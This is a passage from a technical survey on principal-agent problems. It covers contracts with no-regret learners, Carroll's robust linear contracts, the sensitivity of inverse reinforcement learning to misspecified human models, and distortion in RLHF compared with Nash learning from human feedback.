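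Lin and Chen consider a principal that interacts with such an agent over many rounds and need not commit to a strategy in advance. In each round, the agent decides how to respond before it knows the principal's choice. If the principal does the same thing every round, the agent's behaviour is equivalent to a single random choice in which the probability of each action is the fraction of rounds in which the agent took it. The agent's expected loss from this choice, compared with its best action, is at most its average ordinary regret. The principal therefore faces an approximate best response, with δ equal to that average. It can calculate what it can guarantee itself from a limit on the agent's regret, without knowing how the agent learns.

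Because the response is random, δ now limits only the agent's average loss. If δ is 0.01, the agent could take an action that lowers its payoff by 0.1 in one round out of ten. More generally, it could lose √δ with probability √δ, and the principal could lose its whole payoff in those rounds. The principal's average loss can therefore be of order √δ.

In the worker example, the principal gets 0.38 with a bonus of 0.525 if the worker never loses as much as 0.01 on any project. If only the worker's average loss is at most 0.01, the principal's best bonus is about 0.58. The worker then loses 0.032 each time it chooses low effort, so it can do so on about 31% of projects. The principal gets 0.336 from high effort and 0.168 from low effort, or about 0.28 on average, so it loses 0.12 instead of 0.02.

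An approximate response can also favour the principal. If the worker willingly gives up 0.01, a bonus of 0.475 is enough for high effort, and the principal gets 0.42. No strategy yields more from a worker whose average swap regret is 0.01. The principal's payoff could thus be 0.12 below the ordinary optimum or 0.02 above it. Lin and Chen prove that this asymmetry is general. Against a no-swap-regret learner with average swap regret δ, the principal's possible loss is of order √δ and the possible gain is of order δ. For this worker, their formulas give much looser limits on the principal's payoff, with an upper limit of about 0.51 and no useful lower limit.

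With standard learning algorithms, the agent's total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the limit on the principal's gain then takes four times as many rounds, and halving the limit on its loss takes sixteen times as many. In some problems, a loss of order √δ is possible whatever the principal does.

### Exploiting a learner

The upper limit does not apply to every no-regret learner, because a principal that changes its strategy over time can sometimes exploit the agent. Suppose high effort costs the worker 0.27 instead of 0.25, so that the best fixed bonus is 0.55 and gives the principal 0.36 per project. Suppose also that the worker always takes the action that would have earned it the most in total so far. This worker belongs to a class that Lin and Chen call mean-based learners, which includes several popular algorithms.

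The principal offers 0.55 on the first 100 projects and nothing on the next 340. In the first phase, high and low effort would each earn the worker 17 in total, and the worker breaks the tie in favour of high effort. Once the bonus stops, high effort costs 0.27 per project and low effort only 0.05, so low effort has the higher cumulative payoff. Its lead of 17 over idling shrinks by 0.05 per project, so the worker makes a low effort for no pay for 17/0.05 = 340 projects. The principal earns 36 in the first phase and 136 in the second, an average of about 0.39 per project.

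The worker gains 17 in the first phase and loses it all in the second. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because no single action taken throughout would have done better. Its swap regret is 17, because it would have gained that much more by replacing its low efforts with idling and keeping its high ones.

Lin and Chen prove that exploitation is possible in a game where a sender knows which of two states has occurred and signals to a receiver. Halfway through, the sender swaps the meanings of its signals, and while the receiver is slow to adapt, the sender earns about 0.5 per round on average instead of 0. The paper's payoff table has an entry of −2 that would cancel this gain, but the proof uses 0 for that entry, and the example works with 0.

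A no-swap-regret learner is safe from such tactics. If we group the rounds by the agent's action, low swap regret means that the action in each group was close to a best response to that group's average contract. The principal therefore earned what it would have earned by offering one of these average contracts at random to an agent that responds almost optimally. Against such an agent, it can't do much better than OPT. In the worker example, the average bonus across the low-effort rounds is zero, and low effort is not a good response to a bonus of zero.

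This argument allows the principal to have private information, as the sender does, but not the agent. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and on Stackelberg games with privately informed followers, in which the principal can sometimes do much better than OPT even against a no-swap-regret learner. When the agent has private information, the analysis has to group rounds by the agent's type as well as its action, so different types can end up with different average contracts. In a single interaction, a principal that cannot see an agent's type couldn't reserve a contract for one type, because any agent could claim it. Swap regret doesn't enforce this restriction, because it measures only what the agent could gain by switching actions, not by behaving like another type. How much a principal can gain in such cases is an open question.

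## What can a principal guarantee when some of the agent's options are unknown?

An agent that makes no mistakes can still surprise a principal by taking an action the principal never considered. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied a principal that knows only some of the agent's actions, including at least one whose expected output exceeds its cost to the agent. The agent may have any number of other actions, and the principal does not know how likely they are. Costs, payments and output cannot be negative, and the agent always picks the action that is best for itself. The principal judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the principal's lowest expected payoff across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

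### Sharing the output

Suppose the principal gives the agent a fixed share α of the output, and a known action has expected output y and cost c. Carroll derives the guarantee in three steps.

1. The agent can always fall back on the known action, which gives it αy − c. Anything it does instead must give it at least as much.
2. The agent's expected pay equals its payoff plus the cost of its action. Since costs are not negative, its pay is also at least αy − c.
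3. For every unit the agent gets, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α. The principal therefore gets at least (αy − c)(1 − α)/α.

The principal cannot count on more than this, because the agent might have a costless action that pays it barely more than its fallback. Multiplying out the guarantee gives y + c − αy − c/α. A larger share gives away more output but also improves the agent's fallback. The guarantee is largest at α = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)². A principal that knows several actions calculates this value for each and targets the action with the highest value.

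The guarantee is about 0.167 for the worker's low effort, at a share of 0.354, and about 0.156 for high effort, at a share of 0.559. The principal's best guarantee is therefore about 0.167, compared with the 0.40 it gets when it knows every action.

| Bonus t | Worker's fallback | Principal's guarantee | Principal's payoff if no unknown actions exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.259 |
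| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.400 |
| 0.559 | 0.197 | 0.156 | 0.353 |

The principal now targets low effort because only the worker's fallback counts towards the guarantee. At a bonus of 0.5, high and low effort both give the worker 0.15. The worker would abandon either one for a costless shortcut that succeeds slightly more than 30% of the time, so the greater output of high effort adds nothing to the guarantee. To make high effort a strong fallback, the principal has to cover a cost equal to 31% of the expected output from high effort, compared with 12.5% for low effort. The choice is close, and the principal would target high effort if it cost less than about 0.236.

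An unknown action that benefits the agent can still hurt the principal, although *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a comparison of two research traditions, interprets Carroll's result to mean that any such action benefits both. If the shortcut succeeds 31% of the time, a worker with a bonus of 0.5 gains 0.005 by switching to it from high effort, while the principal's payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.155. Sharing the output ties the principal's payoff to the worker's pay, but the worker also gains by saving effort.

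Without limited liability, unknown actions would not harm the principal, who could sell the project to the worker for 0.55, as before. The worker would keep the gain from any better method they found.

### Why a fixed share does best

Carroll proves that no other form of contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. The worker's project has only two outcomes, so few other forms are possible. Suppose that an unknown action might half-finish the project, for an output of 0.5, and that the principal pays 0.4 for half-finished work and 0.5 for finished work. The worker's fallback is still 0.15.

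The principal keeps 0.1 on a half-finished project, a quarter of what it pays the worker, and keeps as much as it pays on a finished one. It is therefore guaranteed at least a quarter of the worker's expected pay, or 0.0375. It would get exactly that if the worker had a costless action that half-finished the project 37.5% of the time.

If the principal raises the payment for a finished project to 0.8, it keeps an amount equal to a quarter of the worker's pay in both cases. The contract is then linear, with a 0.8 share for the worker. The higher payment raises the worker's fallback to 0.39, which raises the principal's guarantee to 0.0975.

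The general proof works the same way. The principal draws a straight line that never falls below the old payments and touches them where the principal is most exposed. Paying along this line cannot worsen the agent's fallback, and the principal still keeps at least as much for any given pay. If the line starts above zero, the principal subtracts the constant, which does not affect the agent's choice.

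Carroll warns against citing this theorem to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows every action. The best share in those models is usually different, as in the worker example, where it is 0.5 instead of 0.354.

### Choosing the bonus at random

Each contract has its own worst case. The shortcut that succeeds 31% of the time is nearly the worst possible for a bonus of 0.5, but with a bonus of 0.52 the worker would return to high effort and the principal would get 0.384. Carroll shows more generally that a principal that knew the full set of actions could always do better than its best guarantee.

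The principal can exploit this by drawing the bonus at random and telling the worker the result before work starts. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best such lottery. Its guarantee is the highest value, over all shares α, of the agent's fallback divided by −ln(1 − α). In the worker example, the best lottery draws bonuses between 0 and 0.68, with a median of about 0.43. It raises the guarantee by more than half, from 0.167 to about 0.258, and high effort is again the action that determines the guarantee.

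Kambhampati and colleagues prove that every contract in the lottery should still be linear. They also show that the lottery can multiply the guarantee by any factor, however large, if the principal knows only one action and that action's cost is close enough to its expected output. This gain requires that the worker's options not depend on which contract is drawn. If the worker looks for shortcuts only after seeing its bonus, the principal can again guarantee no more than 0.167.

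### Knowing the actions but not the odds

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the principal knows every action, its cost and its expected output, but not the probability of each outcome. A linear contract's expected payment depends only on expected output, so the principal can still calculate it. Under other contracts, the expected payment can change with the unknown probabilities.

Suppose an agent can produce an output of 1 at no cost, or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal knows these outputs are certain, it pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing otherwise, and keeps 5/3. If it knows only the average outputs, and output may also be 0, the costless action might produce 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Under the same contract, the agent would then choose the costless action, because it would earn 4/9 from that action and nothing, after costs, from the other. The principal would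 keep only 5/9, whereas the best linear contract guarantees it 1.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short argument for why a linear contract always does at least as well. Any average output can come from a mixture of the lowest and highest outcomes alone. When it does, a contract pays the same on average as a straight line between its payments for those two outcomes. In the example, this line pays the agent a 4/9 share, which also leaves the principal 5/9. Zuo extends the result to jobs with several tasks, where the two-outcome argument no longer works. The best contract there pays a fixed rate for the measured result of each task.

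This kind of ignorance cannot arise in the worker example, because each project either succeeds or fails and its expected output therefore determines its chance of success. The principal still gets 0.40.

The best guarantee does not always come from a linear contract. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) studies a principal who has seen how the agent responds to certain contracts but doesn't know what the agent's actions cost. The principal's best guarantee comes from a mixture of those contracts and one that gives the agent the entire output. If the earlier contracts were not linear, the mixture generally won't be either.

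### Worst payoff or worst regret

When only the agent's costs are uncertain, the principal can also compare contracts by regret. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) uses the best contract for each possible set of costs as the benchmark. A contract's worst-case regret is the most it could fall short of that benchmark.

Suppose the principal knows all three of the worker's actions, but high effort could cost the worker anything from 0.15 to 0.29. The table shows the principal's payoff at three of these costs.

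| Bonus t | Cost 0.15 | Cost 0.25 | Cost 0.29 | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Best for each cost | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | | |

A principal that maximises its worst payoff offers a bonus of 0.125 and is sure of 0.35 from low effort. It forgoes the 0.60 that a bonus of 0.25 would earn if high effort has a low cost. A principal that minimises its worst regret offers 0.5, which always comes within 0.20 of the best contract's payoff but may earn only 0.20. The first criterion suits a principal that can't tolerate a low payoff, while the second gives weight to missed opportunities as well as bad results. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that worst-case regret also limits the principal's average regret, whatever the probabilities of the different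 costs.

They prove that if rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and no cost is uncertain by more than d, some contract has a worst-case regret of at most 4√(2d). The principal can construct it by taking the best contract for one possible set of costs and moving each payment part of the way towards the reward, as it would for an agent that makes small mistakes. Purely linear contracts are not always enough. The bound is informative only when d is small. In the worker example, d is 0.14, which gives a bound above 2, and d must be below about 0.03 to bring it below 1.

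Even so, small uncertainties can be expensive. In an example from Bernasconi and colleagues, an agent can deliver a reward of 1 with certainty or, at no cost, deliver it 80% of the time. The certain option costs the agent either 0 or 0.02, and the principal doesn't know which. If the principal pays nothing, it gets 1 when the cost is 0 and 0.80 when the cost is 0.02. If it pays 0.1 for success, it gets 0.90 in either case, which is the most it can get at the higher cost. Each contract has a worst-case regret of 0.10, and no other single contract does better. Choosing between the two by coin toss reduces this to 0.05, and their theorem implies that nothing can reduce it further.

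Durandard and Ghersengorin (2024) apply the regret criterion to a regulator who decides which contracts a firm may offer, without knowing the workers' possible actions or the firm's production cost. The regulator minimises its worst-case regret by setting a minimum piece rate, which is again a form of output sharing, though under a different criterion. Carroll mentions a third criterion, based on the ratio of the principal's payoff to the first-best surplus, which Hurwicz and Shapiro used in 1978. He considers the plain payoff more natural but calls the choice a matter of taste.

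### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The worst case in Carroll's basic model is an action that produces output at no cost, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. He shows that a linear contract remains best when the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. The results are also the same if the agent has at most one unknown action, but that action could be almost anything. The theorem would no longer hold if the unknown actions had to resemble the known ones, so it is a poor guide to routine jobs in which workers can only vary familiar methods.

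Carroll also doubts that people who write contracts maximise their worst payoff. He suggests that they use simplified models, as economists do, and settle for a contract that performs reasonably well in many of them. This argument supports linear contracts in general better than it supports the particular share that maximises the guarantee. In the worker example, raising the bonus from 0.354 to 0.5 lowers the guarantee by about a tenth, from 0.167 to 0.15, but raises the payoff from 0.259 to 0.40 if the principal's list was complete. Unless the principal is nearly certain that the worker has a harmful shortcut, 0.5 looks like the better choice.

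Other arguments for linear contracts don't depend on the worst case. For example, the earlier guarantee from *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* uses a probability distribution over the agent's possible costs.

In another respect, Carroll's model is too optimistic. In the model, output cannot fall below a known minimum, and the agent cannot gain much beyond its pay from a harmful action. Carroll says the model is unsuitable if, for instance, the agent might be able to steal all the output.

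The shortcut that did damage of 5 shows how much the minimum matters. Suppose the worker might do damage of up to D, and the principal can see the damage and adjust the bonus. Because the worker cannot pay for damage, the principal can discourage it only by paying the worker a share of the damage it avoids, even when it idles. With a single contract, the guarantee from low effort becomes (√(0.4 + D) − √0.05)² − D, which reaches zero when D is about 0.61. The guarantee from high effort reaches zero at a smaller D, about 0.30. If D is above about 0.61, the principal can guarantee itself no more than it would get by not hiring the worker.

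## What happens when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong?

In the contract models, the principal knows what it wants and is uncertain about the agent. In reward learning, the principal is a person, and an AI system has to infer the person's aims from their behaviour. Its conclusions depend on a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. If that model is wrong, the system can infer the wrong objective even from perfectly accurate observations.

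Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe its three most common behavioural models:

- An optimal person always takes an action with the highest expected return.
- A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action now and behaving optimally afterwards. The number β is the person's choice sharpness. Choices are almost random when β is near zero and almost optimal when it is large.
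- A maximum causal entropy person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is α times the entropy of the choice at each step.

For a single decision, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are the same if β = 1/α. They can differ when one decision leads to another. Suppose one door leads to a room with one prize, another door leads to a room with two prizes of the same value, and the person can take only one prize. Without discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the two doors equally often. A maximum causal entropy person picks the second door twice as often, because that door leaves more room for randomness later.

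Inverting a behavioural model means finding a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour. If a person chooses coffee over tea 88% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that the reward for coffee is higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With β = 2, the difference would be only about 1, but the person would still prefer coffee. In general, a wrong value of β or α only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

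Optimal behaviour can reveal less about a person's rewards than behaviour with a known bias, as Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021. An optimal person who always chooses coffee must like it at least as much as tea, but we can't tell how much more they like it. Likewise, a person whose rewards for three actions are (0, 1, 2) always takes the third action, and so does a person with rewards (1, 0, 2). These two reward functions are 0.5 apart by the STARC distance, so the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the person really is optimal.

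### When small biases cause large errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct behavioural model guarantees that the inferred reward is nearly correct. The reward depends on unknown parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the person. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and the inference error by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

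The first result is negative and applies to problems with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take. The error can be about half the width of the range of possible values. The theorem states a larger error, but that is impossible when the inferred θ is in the middle of the range.

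In their example, the person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward is higher for low numbers if θ is near 0 and for high numbers if θ is near 1. The person's θ is near 0, but the person greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1 and so chooses 1. A learner that sees only this choice infers that θ is near 1. The bias hardly affects the KL divergence because the interval is narrow.

For the same reason, the learner is unlikely to see such a choice. The bias in the example makes numbers in the interval a billion times more likely. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks a number in it less than once in a thousand decisions, and a learner that saw many decisions would rarely be misled. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unrealistic because it places the bias at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

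### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. This requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in θ by at least a fixed amount, c. When data are unlimited, there is a short argument for the bound:

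1. The learner chose the inferred θ because, under its model, this value explains the data at least as well as the true θ.
2. No model can explain the data better than the person's true choice probabilities do. The inferred θ's advantage over the true θ is therefore at most the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction at the true θ.
3. By log-concavity, moving a distance e from the best-fitting θ reduces the average log-likelihood by at least ce²/2. So ce²/2 is at most the KL divergence.

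If c is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.02, so the error is at most about 0.14. Halving the bound on the error requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

Log-concavity roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. This condition can fail even in simple problems. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person move up therefore doesn't tell the learner whether θ is low or high.

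Hong and colleagues apply the bound to two common biases. If the person is wrong about how actions affect the world, the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the person's beliefs. If the person is short-sighted, it grows at most in proportion to the difference between the discount factors. But the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound guarantees only that the KL divergence is below 500.

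Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They simulated people crossing three small grids, past lava traps and a safer stopping place worth 1, towards a goal whose value the learner had to infer. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from simulated pilots who misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways or had not finished learning to fly.

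They also collected flights from 10 people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the learner's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot towards the human policy, and the inferred location became more accurate as they did so.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The learner had to infer only one number, from a known range. The model also moved straight towards the true policy, whereas in practice researchers don't know the true policy and may introduce one error while fixing another.

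### How much misspecification a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat the assumed behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy, while the person actually follows another function, g. The learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and looks for a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R*). They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

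1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the learner would also be accurate if its model were correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model cannot explain.
4. f and g are not the same.

Skalse and Abate mostly measure the difference between reward functions with a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, they identify exactly which misspecifications are tolerable. The model is ε-robust if and only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the person's own. Errors in β are therefore harmless, since they only rescale the rewards.

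The optimal model fails the second condition for small ε, so it is not robust to any misspecification at that level of accuracy. The only exception is a single choice between two actions.

### Small changes in the observed policy

This characterisation depends on which reward function the behaviour resembles, not on how far the behaviour is from the model's prediction. Skalse and Abate therefore ask separately whether a small change in behaviour always leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They prove that this holds only if reward functions more than ε apart produce policies more than some fixed δ apart.

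Both noisy models are continuous, and no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The theorem assumes that the distance between policies behaves like Euclidean distance and that the possible reward functions include all those of some fixed size.

A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and rewards (0, 0.01, 0.02) chooses the three actions with probabilities 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7%, while a person with the opposite preferences chooses them with probabilities 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%. An error of less than one percentage point in these probabilities can therefore reverse the inferred preferences. Requiring large rewards doesn't prevent this, because rewards of (100, 100.01, 100.02) give the same probabilities as (0, 0.01, 0.02).

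The problem is much smaller for a person with clearer preferences. With rewards (0, 1, 2), the choice probabilities are about 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. If the learner instead observes 10.0%, 24.5% and 65.5%, the reward function it infers is about 0.014 from the true one. Under either noisy model, a small enough change in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward function if the person's preferences are neither extremely weak nor extremely strong relative to the noise in their choices.

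A person's behaviour can give only weak evidence of a strong preference. For example, a novice may press a lander's buttons almost at random while caring a great deal about landing safely.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Misspecifying the discount factor can also cause large errors. Suppose a person can reach a room directly, for a reward of −0.5, or through a corridor, for a reward of 90 on entering and −100 on leaving one step later. The person's discount factor is 0.91, so the corridor is worth 90 − 91 = −1 and the person goes directly. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 infers that the direct route has the higher return. But at 0.90 the true rewards make the corridor worth 90 − 90 = 0, which is better than −0.5, so the inferred and true reward functions rank the two routes in opposite orders.

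Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the behavioural model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Their theorem covers any model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, which includes all three common models. It holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for any discount factor used to calculate the STARC distance. One would expect a distance of 0.5 between two unrelated reward functions.

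They prove the same for the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. In a version of their example, a person who tries to move right on a slippery grid is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Both functions reverse these signs for moves to the left, so they lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. But if the learner's model leaves out the slipping, one function rewards going right and the other penalises it.

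In both examples, a small misspecification causes a large error only if large rewards nearly cancel. If the discount factors were 0.901 and 0.900, the rewards would have to be 900 for entering the corridor and −1,000 for leaving it to produce the same difference of 1. If only 1% of attempts to move right slipped, the reward for the diagonal moves would have to be 199.

### Why the two analyses disagree

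The theorems are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that a single θ fits the data best. Those assumptions, together with log-concavity, exclude many of the cases that Skalse and Abate rely on. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could cause catastrophically bad inference that goes unnoticed.

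The two papers also measure error differently. The opposite rewards (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01, 0) are close by Euclidean distance but 1 apart by STARC. Acting on the wrong one reduces the person's reward by 0.02. This is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, because 0.02 is small on the original scale, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's, because the person loses everything there was to gain. Skalse and Abate's measure seems more appropriate for preferences that have no natural unit.

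Skalse and Abate's definition is a worst case, so a single pair of reward functions can violate it. They point out that a model may still be accurate with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple and the learner is biased towards simple explanations. The favourable view is reasonable under those conditions, but it depends on an assumption about what people want. If the learner is limited to a few kinds of reward and the true one is not among them, the guarantee no longer applies.

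Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward does not easily solve this problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest joint explanation does not identify both the reward and the behavioural model. The learner may also be wrong about which options the person had, much as a principal may not know all the actions available to its agent. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other sources of data and examining learned rewards carefully before using them.

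### Many people modelled as one

Reward learning can go wrong even when every person follows the assumed behavioural model exactly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is common for language models, developers ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward function to the answers, and train the language model to score highly on it. They usually fit the reward function using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the utility of x minus the utility of y. For two options, this is the same as Boltzmann-rational choice. But developers fit one reward function to everyone's answers, as if one person had given them all.

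In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while one with a distortion of 3 may deliver only a third of it.

Suppose 60% of people value response x at 0.1 and y at 0, while the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 0.9. The average utility is 0.06 for x and 0.36 for y, so y is six times as good.

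| Choice sharpness β | Majority choosing x | Minority choosing x | Everyone choosing x | Response the fitted model picks | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% | y | 0.36 |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | x | 0.06 |

At β = 5, people in the majority often choose y because they hardly care, so their answers show how weak their preference is. At β = 50, almost everyone chooses their own favourite, and the comparison becomes a majority vote. The winning response changes at a β of about 16. For a single person, β only sets the scale of the inferred reward, but in a mixed population it can determine which response wins. Collecting more data or checking the fit would not help, because the fitted model reproduces the overall share of 38% or 60% exactly.

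The sixfold loss depends on comparing utilities between people. If we rescaled each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, x would average 0.6 and y 0.4, so the majority's choice would be better. Gölz and colleagues avoid rescaling by assuming that everyone has the same β, so that people who care more choose more consistently. But someone may also choose consistently because they read the responses carefully, and we can't tell from their choices alone which is the reason.

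### Bounds on distortion

Besides RLHF, Gölz and colleagues analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward function. It sets up a game between two policies, in which each scores when people prefer its response to the other's, and trains the model towards an equilibrium strategy. Their bounds use the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

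| Method | Free to choose any policy | Required to stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D²; at least about β when β is large | At least exponential in β; no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

The reference model is usually the model before this stage of training, and the constraint limits the KL divergence from it. The benchmark is the best policy under the same limit. The results also apply to the more common practice of subtracting a penalty for KL divergence.

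The bound for Nash learning follows from the fact that its policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the limit, including the best one. Gölz and colleagues show that the share of people who prefer x to y, minus one half, is at most β/4 times the average utility of x minus (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2) times that of y. The same holds on average for policies. At β = 5, this gives

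0 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of Nash learning) − 0.493 × (best average utility),

so the best average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times what Nash learning achieves.

To see why no method can do better with one comparison per person, suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. About 2.5% of people value one response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so no method can identify the best response, even though its average utility is about 0.025 and that of each other response is less than 0.01. Even if each person makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

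Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee, but it may still make the same mistake as RLHF in a particular case. With only two responses, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, so at β = 50 it would also choose x and achieve a sixth of the best average utility.

### Why RLHF can do much worse

With more than two responses, RLHF's choice depends on which comparisons people made. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each response any score. A response's rank can therefore change when the mix of alternatives changes, even if nobody's preferences do.

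Gölz and colleagues use this to construct cases in which RLHF performs very badly. The following version sets β to 5:

| Response | Value to 97.5% of people | Value to 2.5% of people | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose almost all comparisons involving a or b are with c. The fitted reward is then slightly higher for b than for a, although a has a much higher average utility. This does no harm if the model can choose c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and splits its other responses evenly between a and b. A model that has to stay close to the reference model can't move much probability to c, so RLHF picks b, and people get about an eighth of the average utility that a would give them. Nash learning picks a, because 71% of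 people prefer it to b. At β = 10, a similar example makes RLHF about 500 times worse than the best policy, while Nash learning is guaranteed to be at most about 5 times worse.

All these bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, so they don't address how well a model generalises across prompts. They suggest that people might choose the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, which implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning. This rate is a guess, and if people made that mistake only once in 10,000 comparisons, β would be about 9.2 and the distortion would roughly double to about 4.6.

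### Is the bad case realistic?

The example depends on most comparisons involving a response that the reference model hardly ever gives. If developers had drawn the pairs from the reference model's output, most comparisons would have been between a and b, and RLHF would have picked a. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in this case.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the exponential result, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It focuses on the mismatch between the training data and the reference model's output, and on RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how high or low a learned reward can go. In the example with β = 5, a floor that gave a and b the same reward would remove the reason to favour b. If the model kept producing each half the time, the average utility would be 0.11,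 and the best policy would be only about 1.8 times as good.

Mismatches can also arise by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of paraphrases in the data can affect the learned reward. Many copies of c would have the same effect as comparing a and b with c more often.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair responses for comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons. Chatbot Arena deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

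## How bad is the worst equilibrium?

A principal who offers a contract to several agents may not get the outcome they expect, even if every agent responds perfectly. An agent's best action may depend on what the others do, so the same payments can support both good and bad behaviour.

Suppose a principal hires two workers for a project worth 1, and effort costs each worker 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.3 if one works and 0 if neither does. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays each worker 0.2 if it did.

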